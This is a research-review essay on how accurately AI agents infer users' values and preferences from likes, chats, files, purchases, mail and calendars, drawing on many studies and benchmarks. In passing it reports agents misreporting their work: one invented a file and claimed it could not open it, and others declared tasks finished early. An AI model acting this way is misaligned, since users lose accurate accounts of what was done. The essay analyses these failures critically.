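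People also stop thinking about their answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among their requests. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check, and the testers weren't risking their own files. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem to pay more attention when there is something to consider.

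Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found something similar with everyday tasks. 113 people supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, a calendar and a trip, and that sometimes went beyond its instructions. Those asked to approve or deny every action allowed 40% of the ones outside the task. Nearly all of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many may have welcomed, so not every approval was a mistake. But about a third also let it read private messages. Another group could set rules in advance, and chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the out-of-task actions the assistant asked about.

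Approvals like these are poor evidence of what people want. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue. An agent that stored each approval as explicit feedback could record its owner's fatigue with prompts as a preference.

The wording of a question can also decide the answer, as the road safety experiment showed. Ruth will probably say yes if her agent asks "Delete 36 unread newsletters?", but she will probably keep them all if it asks whether she still wants to hear from her father's swimming club. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, tried to make trade-offs explicit by giving a benefit and a downside for each option, and an agent could do that here. But the agent has to know about her father already to ask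 the better question, and if it has misread the club's bulletin as junk, it will ask the first one.

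## How closely inferred profiles match what people say they value

The main dispute among the four views is whether a person's records show what that person values. Researchers have tested a broad version of this question since the early 2010s. They ask people to fill in a questionnaire on their personality or values, collect some of their digital traces, and measure how well a program can predict the answers from the traces. Good predictions would favour the behavioural view, since they would mean that what people say about themselves also shows in what they do.

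### Personality from Facebook likes

The best-known early study, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel's *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), used the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, many of whom had also taken a personality test. The likes were for pages about bands, films, brands and much else. The researchers condensed about 56,000 different likes into 100 underlying patterns, trained a model to predict traits from those patterns, and tested it on people whose data had not been used in training.

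The program was most accurate on plain facts. Given one man and one woman, it could tell which was which 93% of the time, and its age predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with people's real ages, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was less accurate on personality, with correlations of 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, and between 0.17 and 0.30 for the other three traits and for satisfaction with life.

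Some of the clues seem arbitrary. For example, liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. A clue like that works only as long as the same sort of people keep liking curly fries.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) then compared a program of this kind with people's friends. The 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item questionnaire. The program's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, and the friends' ratings correlated with them at 0.49. According to the University of Cambridge's *Facebook's Infection*, the program needed 10 likes to beat a colleague, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, 150 to beat a relative and 300 to beat a spouse. The friends and relatives filled in only a ten-item form, which probably put them at some disadvantage.

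One of the study's reviewers wrote in *Does a Computer Know Your Personality Better Than Your Friends?*, a blog post from Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests, that the likes and the friends' ratings captured largely different information. The friends' ratings still had a correlation of 0.42 with people's own scores after controlling for the program's predictions, and the program's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 after controlling for the friends' ratings. So a program can be more accurate than a friend on average and still miss much of what the friend knows.

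Gladstone and colleagues applied the same approach to bank spending in 2019, and Stachl and colleagues applied it to smartphone use in 2020.

### What a correlation means for one person

A program that predicts openness with a correlation of 0.4, about what Kosinski and colleagues achieved, accounts for 16% (0.4 squared) of the variance, a measure of how much people's scores differ from one another. The other 84% comes from things the program has not picked up, including chance variation in how people answered that day.

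It may be easier to imagine picking two people at random and asking the program which of them is more open. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that it is right is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

| Correlation | Share of variance | Two random people in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 63% |
| 0.56 | 31% | 69% |
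| 0.75 | 56% | 77% |

The same formula gives the chance that the program puts someone on the correct side of the average, which is 69% for the 2015 program. Hogan Assessments gives 78%. That figure matches a common shortcut, 1/2 + r/2, which is too high when scores follow a bell curve.

An agent works for one person, and a method that is accurate on average can still misjudge her. Some people's likes suggest that they are one standard deviation more open than average, which would put them ahead of about five-sixths of the population. If the correlation between inferred and actual scores is 0.4, about a third of these people will score below average.

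### From personality to values

These studies were mostly about personality traits, which describe how people tend to behave, and not about values. Most researchers who infer values use a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines them as goals that apply across situations and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. His original list has ten values, nine of which fall into four groups:

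- Openness to change covers self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself) and stimulation.
- Conservation covers security, conformity and tradition.
- Self-transcendence covers benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature).
- Self-enhancement covers achievement and power.

The tenth, hedonism, shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. Openness to change is therefore opposite conservation, and self-transcendence is opposite self-enhancement. A later version divides the circle into 19 values.

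To measure people's values, researchers describe a person, such as someone who thinks being wealthy is important, and ask respondents how much they resemble that person. Researchers often subtract each respondent's average answer from their individual answers, because some people agree with nearly everything. The adjusted scores show how much the respondent cares about each value compared with the others.

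Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, gave 7,633 Americans a Schwartz questionnaire. They also asked them about moral foundations, a rival scheme with five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For a month, 5,008 of the participants let the team record their desktop browsing, and the other 2,625 let it record the websites and apps they used on their phones.

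For each value, the team divided people into a high half and a low half. It then compared pairs of people, one from each half, and measured how often a program gave the higher score to the person from the high half. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the program predicted | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|
| Gender | 90% |
| Ethnicity | 74% |
| Age | 71% |
| Moral foundations | 58–67% |
| Schwartz values | about 60% |

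This test is also easier than ranking two random people, because it leaves out pairs in which both score high or both score low. If scores follow a bell curve, 60% on this test corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.22, equivalent to explaining about 5% of the variance.

Much of what the program did pick up seems to have been religion and politics. For example, using a Bible app predicted a concern for purity. People who preferred Fox News tended to stress loyalty, authority and purity, while those who preferred the Huffington Post tended to stress care and fairness.

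The team recorded only the names of websites, so two people on Wikipedia looked alike whatever they were reading, which probably limited the program's accuracy. More websites didn't help much either. Among the 1,210 people with the most varied browsing, accuracy barely improved after the program had about 40 of a person's websites. Kalimeri and colleagues also mention an earlier program that used the words in people's social media posts and scored between 56% and 61% on Schwartz values.

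### A month of conversation

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested how well a language model could infer the values of 20 people, most of them in their early twenties, from their chat messages. Each person spent about a month talking to a chatbot called Day and sent about 160 messages, on subjects ranging from dinner to burnout. Day's instructions were to be a curious friend, and did not include asking about values. A language model then read each person's messages and predicted their answers to a 57-question Schwartz values questionnaire.

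The model's profiles agreed moderately with people's own, with a rank correlation of about 0.58. The model matched a person's answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on a six-point scale 64% of the time. The 64% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers would come within one point between a third and a half of the time, and always answering 4 would come within one point of every answer from 3 to 5.

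A program can also do well if it predicts what people in general value. To account for this, Yun and colleagues calculated weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
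| Wealth | 49% | 0.11 |
| A secure and stable society | 54% | 0.08 |
| Thinking for oneself | 75% | 0.01 |

For the value of thinking for oneself, the model's rating was within one point of the person's own rating three-quarters of the time, but agreement between the two was no better than chance. This is probably because nearly everyone rated the value highly. The model correctly inferred that these people valued independent thought, as most people do, but not which of them valued it most. All of these figures are rough because the sample included only 20 people.

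The model tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues suspect this bias came from its training data. For an agent that sorts personal files, underestimating tradition is probably the worse mistake, because people keep many things of no practical use out of attachment to a family or custom.

The model also made errors by treating silence as indifference. One man rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought the subject up. It also read too much into small details. It inferred that another man cared little about being wealthy, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, though he had rated wealth 5. An agent that reads receipts will see many small purchases like this and could misread them in the same way.

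In a blind comparison, 15 of 20 participants (75%) chose the chart based on their own questionnaire answers over the model's chart as the better picture of their values. If people couldn't tell the charts apart, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the preference is probably real.

### Different values with different people

A participant who had talked to Day mostly about work pointed out that its impression of her could only reflect how she was at work. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied this directly in *Value Faces*. Eighteen people supplied 79 chat logs from services such as iMessage, WhatsApp, Discord and Slack, each covering one relationship or group. The team's system split the logs into separate conversations wherever there was a gap of more than two hours. A language model rated each conversation for the ten Schwartz values, or recorded that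 it contained no evidence. The system averaged the ratings into a separate profile for each relationship, giving more weight to the more revealing conversations.

The profiles differed enough to be recognisable. A program given the value ratings of a conversation it had not seen picked the right relationship 37% of the time, compared with 23% for guessing. Before seeing any results, participants also said whether they showed more of a certain value towards one person or group than another. When they chose one, they agreed with the system 71% of the time. But the team asked only about the largest differences the system had found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones would probably be lower.

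One man came across as higher in power and lower in benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. A woman was surprised that her messages with her boss scored high on self-direction, until she reread them and realised how much her boss let her choose her own path. Another man's high achievement score in a chat group for people who race through video games mostly reflected what the group was for.

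Koo and colleagues conclude that the values someone expresses in a relationship are not simply a noisy measure of the values they hold. Noise would average out over enough emails, but if a person has good reasons to be brisk with suppliers and gentle with her sister, reading more of her emails to suppliers won't correct the impression that she is brisk.

Suppose Ruth manages building projects and connects only her work account. The agent sees deadlines, quotes and polite insistence, and concludes that she puts achievement first and likes to follow rules. It finds almost nothing about her daughter or her father. This profile may be exactly right for drafting a reply to a contractor. But if the product stores it in a general user model and later uses it to plan a family birthday, that would be over-personalisation, which means applying a conclusion about a person where it is not relevant. Storing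 the conclusion as "puts deadlines first in work email" would make the mistake less likely.

Adding a personal account would help, but perhaps less than one would hope, because the relationships that matter most may leave the least text. One participant texted his friends but phoned his father about anything substantial, and another said he called people or met them for important conversations.

### Whether self-report is the right standard

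All these studies use people's own answers as the truth, but those answers can change when people retake a test. When the volunteers in Kosinski and colleagues' study took the openness test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50. The program's predictions from likes correlated with openness scores at 0.43, not far below that. For the other traits, the program's correlations were roughly half of those between two sittings of the test.

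The questionnaire in *AI and My Values* had a similar weakness. It used three questions to measure how much people valued thinking for themselves, but their answers to the three were only weakly correlated. No program could have predicted such a score well, so the questionnaire partly explains the kappa of 0.01. Some participants also realised later that they had misread questions. One explained that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale, and another hesitated over "secure and stable" because agreeing might make her sound like a Republican.

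A harder problem is that people answering questionnaires may describe who they would like to be. One PhD student thought that a wish to be rich had leaked into his chats, and that people answer questionnaires partly to make themselves feel better. If a value is something he would stand by on reflection, and he would reject this wish, then it is not one of his values, however often it appears in his chats, though a defender of the behavioural view could say that the chats showed what he really valued.

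Researchers can also judge a profile by how well it predicts facts about a person's life. Youyou and colleagues tested their program's judgements against outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. For some of these outcomes, the judgements were better predictors than people's self-reported personality scores. But correctly predicting that someone drinks does not show that he thinks drinking is important.

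Outside judges don't offer a firm standard either. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained 1,079 Americans in the Schwartz scheme and asked each to identify the values expressed in 30 social media posts. The average rank correlation was 0.20 between two people's ratings of the same post, and 0.165 between people's ratings and those of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Small differences in rating lower this measure a lot, so people agree more than 0.20 suggests. Still, part of the disagreement came from the judges themselves. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly a judge held the value helped to predict whether they saw it in other people's posts. When the researchers adjusted a model to each judge, using that judge's answers to 25 extra questions, the correlation between the model's and the judge's ratings rose to 0.33.

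Self-report is probably still the best available standard for values. But an agent could not tell from a high benevolence score whether Ruth wants to keep the swimming-club bulletin for her father's sake or have an emptier inbox and more time for her daughter.

### When a profile feels right

A person's feeling that a profile fits is weaker evidence than it seems. Yun and colleagues showed their participants unlabelled answers to questions such as what the wealthy owe to society, and asked how much each answer was like them. On a scale where 0% means "not like me at all" and 100% means "very much like me", the average ratings were:

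| What the model based its answers on | Rating |
|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 77% |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 73% |
| Randomly chosen values | 51% |
| The opposite of the participant's views | 35% |

Answers based on random values scored 51%, and some participants said they were nice, or general enough to suit anyone. So 77% is a good score, but it is fairer to compare it with 51% than with zero. The answers based on chats also imitated people's way of writing, and a single rating could not separate "this sounds like me" from "I believe this". Participants gave the opposite answers lower ratings, so their approval can at least rule out gross errors.

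A fluent explanation can also change someone's mind. When the man who had rated a secure and stable country 5 read the model's reasons for giving it 2, he decided the model was right and he just didn't think about it. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have been talked out of something he believed. A woman who had rated caring for nature 5 accepted the model's 2 as fair because she cared a lot but did little about it. She was agreeing about her behaviour and still held the value. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants thought that AI can understand human values, although 15 had judged its chart of their own values the worse of two.

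Koo and colleagues reduced this problem by recording people's opinions before showing them any results. One man found that some of his profiles were the complete opposite of what he had answered. He read the conversations they were based on and said he couldn't dispute the logic. If the team had asked him only afterwards, it would have counted his profiles as a success. In the email study of general user models, by contrast, people judged statements that the system had already written about them.

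An agent that checks a conclusion with its owner can show the conclusion before or after asking what the owner thinks. Yun and colleagues suggest designs in which people give their own view first.

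## How well agents recover preferences from files, mail and purchases

An agent that books a table needs to know that its owner eats early and avoids seafood restaurants, but it rarely needs to know how highly she rates benevolence. Since 2025, researchers have built many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to test whether an agent can find such preferences in records that contain them and then act on them.

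*PersonaBench* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of how well AI systems recover personal details from a person's digital records. The team used GPT-4o to invent people and write their chats, purchase histories and conversations with an AI assistant, then asked AI systems 582 questions about 15 of them. The best system used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and recovered 28% of the correct details. Even when given the right documents, it recovered only about half.

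### Files

Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built *HippoCamp* from files on real computers. They interviewed more than 100 people, selected some, and merged their files into the computers of three invented owners: a student, a legal executive and a financial analyst. The three computers hold over 2,000 files in total, and the researchers wrote 581 questions about them. Most questions are about facts, such as which class a set of notes comes from. The others, called profiling questions, are about the owner's preferences, routines and ways of working. GPT-4o judged each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer.

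The best system in April 2026 was ChatGPT's agent mode, which correctly answered 62.8% of the factual questions and 48.3% of the profiling questions. An agent running GPT-5.2 came second on profiling with 30.0%. Each owner's profiling scores mostly move in steps of five points, so there were probably about 20 profiling questions per owner. If so, the margin of error on the 48.3% is about 13 points either way.

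The results for ChatGPT's agent mode differed greatly between owners:

| | Student | Legal executive | Financial analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 31.2% | 90.3% | 67.0% |
| Profiling questions | 35.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

About 80% of the legal executive's files are documents, in which it is usually clear who is who. Two-thirds of the student's files are pictures, videos and sound recordings, and other people appear in many of them. An agent may therefore recover a person's preferences well from their work files but poorly from their holiday photos.

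### One question from start to finish

One of the profiling questions is "Based on my records, what do I usually do each week for my health?" The evidence is spread over calendar events, running logs, photos, voice memos, text notes and emails. An agent has to find these among hundreds of other files and extract usable information from each, which for a voice memo means transcribing it. It then has to work out whose health each record is about and separate weekly habits from one-off events.

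Yang and colleagues describe how four systems got this wrong:

- A simple search system fetched Walmart's annual report for 2017, probably because company reports also mention health, and concluded that there was no relevant evidence.
- Search-R1, which alternates between searching and reasoning, gave generic health advice although the relevant files were there.
- The GPT-5.2 agent invented a file called Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt and then reported that it could not open it.
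- ChatGPT's agent mode looked through folder after folder, found genuine health records, and described the routine of the owner's pet.

The last mistake is the hardest to guard against, because the agent could have supported its answer with real records. Most people's accounts contain plenty of material about somebody else, such as a child's dental appointments or a partner's shoe size. The owner would notice the mistake at once if she read the answer, but she might not if the agent used it to plan her week without showing her. None of the systems had a final step for checking the answer against the files.

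Reasoning appears to be most systems' weakest skill in profiling, although Yang and colleagues conclude that the most widespread bottleneck is perception, by which they mean turning photos, recordings and other files into usable evidence. The labels for the two kinds of question seem to be swapped in their breakdown by skill, since the totals under "profiling" follow the factual results given elsewhere in the paper, and vice versa. With the labels corrected, perception is the weak point on factual questions, but seven of the nine systems did worst on reasoning in profiling questions. ChatGPT's agent mode scored 33.8% on reasoning and 55.5% on perception in profiling questions. Better image recognition alone would probably not have stopped it from confusing the owner with the pet.

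### Purchases

Researchers can use shopping records to compare an agent's guess with what a person actually bought. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark built from 5,648 shopping sessions in the logs of a video platform that also sells products. In each session, the shopper searched at least twice, looked at ten or more products or videos, and bought something within half an hour. The agent gets one of the searches, records from the previous 60 days, and the products the shopper looked at, 14 on average, and has to pick the one the shopper bought. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

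A shopper might search for "campus ootd" (outfit of the day) early on and "oversized long-sleeve" later. Given early searches, the best system picked the right product 26.9% of the time. That system was GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, using searches that GPT-4.1 had rewritten based on the shopper's history. Given later searches, GPT-5.2 reached 43.3%.

The team also measured how much the history helped, and compared GPT-5.2 with UniSAR, a conventional recommender trained on shoppers' past searches and purchases:

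| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, early search | 23.8% | 25.6% |
| UniSAR, early search | 14.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2, later search | 33.4% | 37.4% |
| UniSAR, later search | 18.3% | 29.2% |

On the early searches, the history raised UniSAR's score by 12 points and GPT-5.2's by less than two. UniSAR had more room to improve because it started with less information about the products. Still, the history evidently contained useful information that GPT-5.2 did not extract, which supports the behavioural view's claim that better inference would help.

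The shopper's later search helped GPT-5.2 more than her whole history did. Asking her for a few more words at the start might not help as much, because she typed that search after looking at many products, perhaps with the one she wanted already in mind, and might not have been able to supply those words earlier.

The choice of wrong answers greatly affects scores on this kind of test. When random products replaced the ones the shopper had considered, GPT-5.2's score on the early searches rose from 25.6% to 95.9%. The model could rule out unrelated products when someone was looking for a campus outfit, but it could seldom identify which of several similar tops she had preferred.

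No agent could score 100% on the harder version. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that purchases also depend on what is in stock and what the platform shows first. A shopper choosing among similar tops might also pick a different one tomorrow. Nobody knows how far 26.9% is from the best possible score. The right product was among GPT-5.2's top five 78% of the time, compared with about 35% for guessing, so the model would be more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for buying something unsupervised.

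### Mail, calendars and accounts together

A personal agent also has to operate software, so it can fail even if it understands its owner perfectly. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities together in *MyPCBench*. They built a desktop computer for Michael Scott, the manager in the American sitcom *The Office*, with 17 imitation web services, 1,162 emails, 656 calendar events and 1,429 bank transactions. The records are consistent with one another, so a trip to Philadelphia appears in his mail, calendar, messages and bank account. The 184 tasks come from requests that real users of the agent OpenClaw described. Another language model checks the agent's work against a list of requirements, and the agent must meet all of them to complete the task.

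Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of the tasks, compared with 39.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23.9% for GPT-5.4. Eleven of the tasks involved inferring a habit, such as what Michael usually tips on food deliveries. Opus completed nine of these, and GPT-5.4 completed none.

GPT-5.4's results may reflect its tools and a tendency to stop early rather than an inability to recognise a habit. Michael has 300 food orders, and reading them from screenshots takes many steps. Each model had the tools its maker normally supplies, so Claude had a command line and GPT-5.4 did not. Claude often used it to get data directly from the services instead of clicking through their pages. GPT models were also especially prone to declaring a task finished too early.

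Jang and colleagues sorted the reasons for failure across all six models they tested:

| Reason | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Skipped an app it needed | 578 |
| Stopped too early | 532 |
| Gave up after an error | 123 |
| Left a piece of work incomplete | 90 |
| Invented personal data | 36 |

Most of these are operational failures, and invented personal data accounts for less than 3%. The largest category is ambiguous, though, because an agent that never opened the chat app may have been careless or may not have realised that the chats mattered.

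Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *P-ContextBench*, removed the operating part. In this test from October, the model receives all of an invented person's messages and calendar entries at once, so it has nothing to search for or click on. The records only hint at the facts. For example, pharmacy pickups and payments may point to an illness that no message names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the five models:

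| What the question requires | Average score | Full marks in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A fact from one app | 94.8% | 84.9% |
| A fact from two apps combined | 86.0% | 59.1% |
| What has changed and what is true now | 72.9% | 30.8% |
| A motive, identity or other personal pattern | 74.5% | 32.4% |

(The averages must include partial credit. If Sonnet had earned full marks on 74.5% of pattern questions in each of three independent attempts, it would have done so in all three at least 41% of the time.)

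Since PersonaBench, plain facts have become fairly easy for models to recover, at least when they are given all the records, but patterns remain harder. Across the models, 65% of the errors on pattern questions came from leaving out a fact that the conclusion depended on. In another 29%, the model mentioned relevant evidence but did not draw the right inference from it. Because the models had no software to operate, these errors were failures to understand the person.

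### Long histories in which people change

A person's old preferences may not suit their current circumstances. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, August 2026) introduced IBA-Bench to test whether agents account for this. GPT-5.1 generated the benchmark's 6,962 tasks, along with long histories in which only about one exchange in a hundred is relevant. In the paper's leading example, a man who loves spicy food has just had a wisdom tooth out and asks his agent to order dinner. According to Song and colleagues, current agents typically order something spicy, even though they can recall the extraction when asked about it.

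The score is the share of hidden requirements that the agent's action meets. Among models with an ordinary search tool, GPT-5-mini scored highest, at 70.1%. The team's own agent, which turns what it finds into a plan before acting, reached 81.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2. All the models were better at answering questions about a preference than at following it. Ruth's agent might likewise be able to tell her that her father ran the swimming club but still delete the bulletin.

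*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) tests agents that order deliveries, arrange local services and book travel for 56 invented users. The users have more than 2,000 preferences in total, some of which appear, change or disappear between tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 50.3% of tasks on average and 33.7% in all four attempts. Its average fell to 45.4% when it had to rely on its own notes instead of the full history.

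The team then gave models the users' true preferences, but Claude still scored only 51.2% and DeepSeek 52.7%. This suggests that inferring preferences is a small part of the problem. The agents often picked a popular or highly rated option over one that suited the user.

A September test of web browsing suggests the opposite. *ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that depend on one or two preferences, such as estimating a journey time for someone who always cycles. Gemini 3 Pro completed 15.6% of the tasks when it had to infer the preference from past browsing sessions, and 82.9% when it was told the preference. Two people who looked at similar sessions identified the preference 85.8% of the time, so the sessions usually contained enough information to infer it.

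Differences between the tests probably explain this. Once an agent knows that someone cycles, estimating the journey time is routine, whereas VitaBench's agents have to satisfy several preferences during a long booking. Shin and colleagues' agent also saw parts of only two past sessions, while the human judges saw the relevant session. A similarity search chose those parts, and a small model, GPT-5-nano, interpreted them. The 15.6% may therefore reflect a weak search more than Gemini's ability to read behaviour.

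Other evidence also suggests that choosing the right records matters. In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models invented app histories in August and had another model rate, from 1 to 5, how well their advice suited the user. The best score was 3.90 (a Gemini Flash model) when models saw the full history and 4.07 (Kimi-K2.6) when they saw only the relevant records. Larger models were not reliably better. With the full history, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 2.42, while a version less than half its size scored 2.60.

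### Whether the scores would hold for real owners

Most of these tests guarantee that the records contain the answer. For HippoCamp, Yang and colleagues kept only people with stable habits whose files supported each key fact in at least two independent places, and excluded people whose records had gaps. Brown and colleagues had a second model try to recover each hidden fact, and rewrote the clues if it couldn't. Tan and colleagues made sure that every detail they asked about appeared in the records.

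Tests that include only questions the records can answer make agents look better than they would in ordinary use. Suppose the records contain the answer for half of the decisions an agent faces, and the agent gets 75% of those right. It would then be right 37.5% of the time overall, plus any lucky guesses on the other half. Nobody has measured how often people's records actually contain the answer, and it surely varies from person to person.

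Planted clues are also tidier than real ones. In *iPrefBench*, for instance, a bank transfer comes with the explanation that it is for monthly savings. When a language model writes the records, it relies on common associations about what a cyclist or a thrifty person would do, and the model being tested has probably learned the same ones. Real people fit these associations less closely. A keen cyclist may drive everywhere for a month because her bike is broken, and never mention it.

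Zhang and colleagues measured part of this difference for LUNAR. They compared how much people did in real and synthetic app histories, using a measure of divergence that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Two sets of real histories differed by 0.037. Synthetic histories differed from real ones by 0.330 when the model had no real logs to guide it, and by 0.105 when it did. Real and synthetic histories were much closer in times of day. Real logs therefore make synthetic histories more lifelike, but the measure does not test whether the invented people have lifelike reasons for what they do.

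The Qwen model that generated the browsing sessions for AdaptArena got the lowest score of the six models Shin and colleagues tested. This counts against the suspicion that models simply recognise their own kind of writing.

Real data brings other problems. Each computer owner in HippoCamp is a composite of several people's files, with private material replaced by generated or reproduced versions. The team checked for contradictions, but a composite computer could still be harder to interpret than a real one. For APeB, Yang and colleagues used only people who had been active on the platform every day for a month, so the results may not apply to people who shop there only occasionally.

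The scores may also be too low for today's agents, because they come from models that the leading companies have since replaced. Some of the failures were basic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on HippoCamp in one setting because it could not reliably open the files. Newer models will probably make fewer such mistakes. Progress on preferences may be slower, since Chen and colleagues found that stronger models made fewer tool errors but still struggled with what the user wanted.

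Even a perfect score would mostly show knowledge of habits and preferences. The pattern questions in P-ContextBench come closer to values, but a language model wrote the correct answers about people who don't exist, so nobody can confirm them. HippoCamp is better in this respect because some of its questions came from people who had contributed files and asked about their own routines, but a routine may not reflect a value.

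## Where surface categories mislead

An agent can read all of a person's records correctly and still be wrong about what that person values. A receipt for heavy metal tickets proves that somebody bought them, but the buyer may hate heavy metal. A folder of golf photos or a file with "temp" in its name can mislead in the same way.

Google described several errors of this kind when it launched Personal Intelligence in January 2026. Most of the cases below come from Venkatachary's published list of known problems. The golf photos come from the launch post, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026). The last column lists traces that a typical account might contain.

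| Record | Wrong conclusion | Missing fact | Trace that might supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A receipt for heavy metal tickets | The owner likes heavy metal | For whom: they were a present for her brother | His birthday in the calendar, a message passing on the tickets |
| Videos played on a household account | The owner likes them all | For whom: someone else was watching | The time of day, the device |
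| An order for the first book in a series | She will want the second | Whether it lasted: she returned the book the next day | The refund email |
| A wedding anniversary | She will want a table for two | Whether it lasted: the couple have separated | A change of address, a lawyer's emails |
| Hundreds of photos at a golf course | He loves golf | Why: he goes because he loves his son | Who is holding the club |
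| Frequent visits to coffee shops | A trip to Australia should revolve around coffee | Whether it is relevant now | The request itself, earlier holidays |

Google does not say how often each error occurs. The conclusions are all reasonable guesses, since most people who buy heavy metal tickets like the music. An agent that relied on such guesses would usually be right, but it could not tell from the receipt when it was wrong.

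### For whom

Gifts reveal something about the buyer, though recommender researchers have long treated them as noise. In *When relevance is not Enough* (2014), a study of fashion shopping, people were more willing to give items they liked themselves, but they would also give a few items they disliked. One woman said she would pick classic styles for herself but "something more fun or cute" for her young niece. A gift is therefore weak evidence of the buyer's taste and much better evidence that she cares about the recipient. An agent that discarded gift receipts would lose that second, more valuable kind of evidence.

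Shared accounts are harder because nobody marks which person did what. Most recommenders assume that each account belongs to one person, as *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) points out. Suppose a father gives romantic comedies five stars and his son gives them one. A program that averages their ratings will give the genre a middling score, and may recommend films that neither of them wants to see. Their combined ratings may also look like the erratic ratings of one person.

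*Guess Who Rated This Movie* (2012) tested whether a program could detect shared accounts from film ratings alone. The program could flag a group of accounts that included about 70% of the shared ones, but about 40% of the flagged accounts belonged to one person. An agent that split every flagged account would therefore often divide one person with varied tastes into two. *Time Interval-enhanced Graph Neural Network for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendation* (2022) describes earlier methods that identified users by both what they liked and when they watched. If cartoons play at four and crime dramas at ten, the household probably contains a child. But the 2012 paper also warns that identifying the people behind an account may breach their privacy, and the son in this example never agreed to let his father's agent profile him.

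Conversations with chatbots can also mix one person's preferences with another's. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,000 invented users with more than 20,000 preferences, most of them hidden in everyday requests. For example, a user might ask for help wording an email that happens to mention what he eats. Sometimes the user pastes in text that someone else wrote, and the preference is that person's. The paper tests six OpenAI models from 2025 on questions where only one of four answers suits the user.

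The models were right about users' own preferences 42.1% of the time, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to keep someone else's preferences apart from the user's. Guessing among four answers would be right 25% of the time, so the other person's preferences may have misled the models. However, the margin of error is nearly 12 points, so they may have done no worse than chance.

### Whether it lasted

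According to Venkatachary, Gemini often treats a transaction record as proof of a completed action. When somebody orders a book or reserves a table, the confirmation email stays in her mailbox unchanged even if she later returns the book or cancels the reservation. The correction is usually in a separate email with a different subject line and possibly a different sender, so an agent that searches for "books she has bought" may never retrieve it. This is one of the easier errors to fix, because a program can look for a refund or cancellation whenever it finds an order.

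Calendar entries have the same weakness. An entry shows that somebody made a commitment, but not whether she kept it or how much it mattered to her. There is little direct evidence on this, since the study of Microsoft employees' calendars described earlier examined which events were memorable, not which were important.

The number of calendar entries is a particularly poor guide to what a person values. A weekly staff meeting produces about fifty entries a year from a single click, possibly a manager's, while visits to a friend in hospital may produce none. A wedding anniversary repeats every year until someone deletes it, so it may still appear on the calendar of someone going through a divorce. How the owner handles an entry is better evidence. If she has moved a lunch three times without cancelling it, she probably wants to have it.

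A divorce is harder for an agent to detect than a returned purchase, which produces a refund email. The evidence may be spread across a new address, a lawyer's letters and a change in whom the person photographs, none of which is conclusive alone. Google says it aims to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. An agent that applied a similar rule to divorce would avoid some intrusive guesses, but it would be more likely to suggest an anniversary dinner to someone whose marriage has ended.

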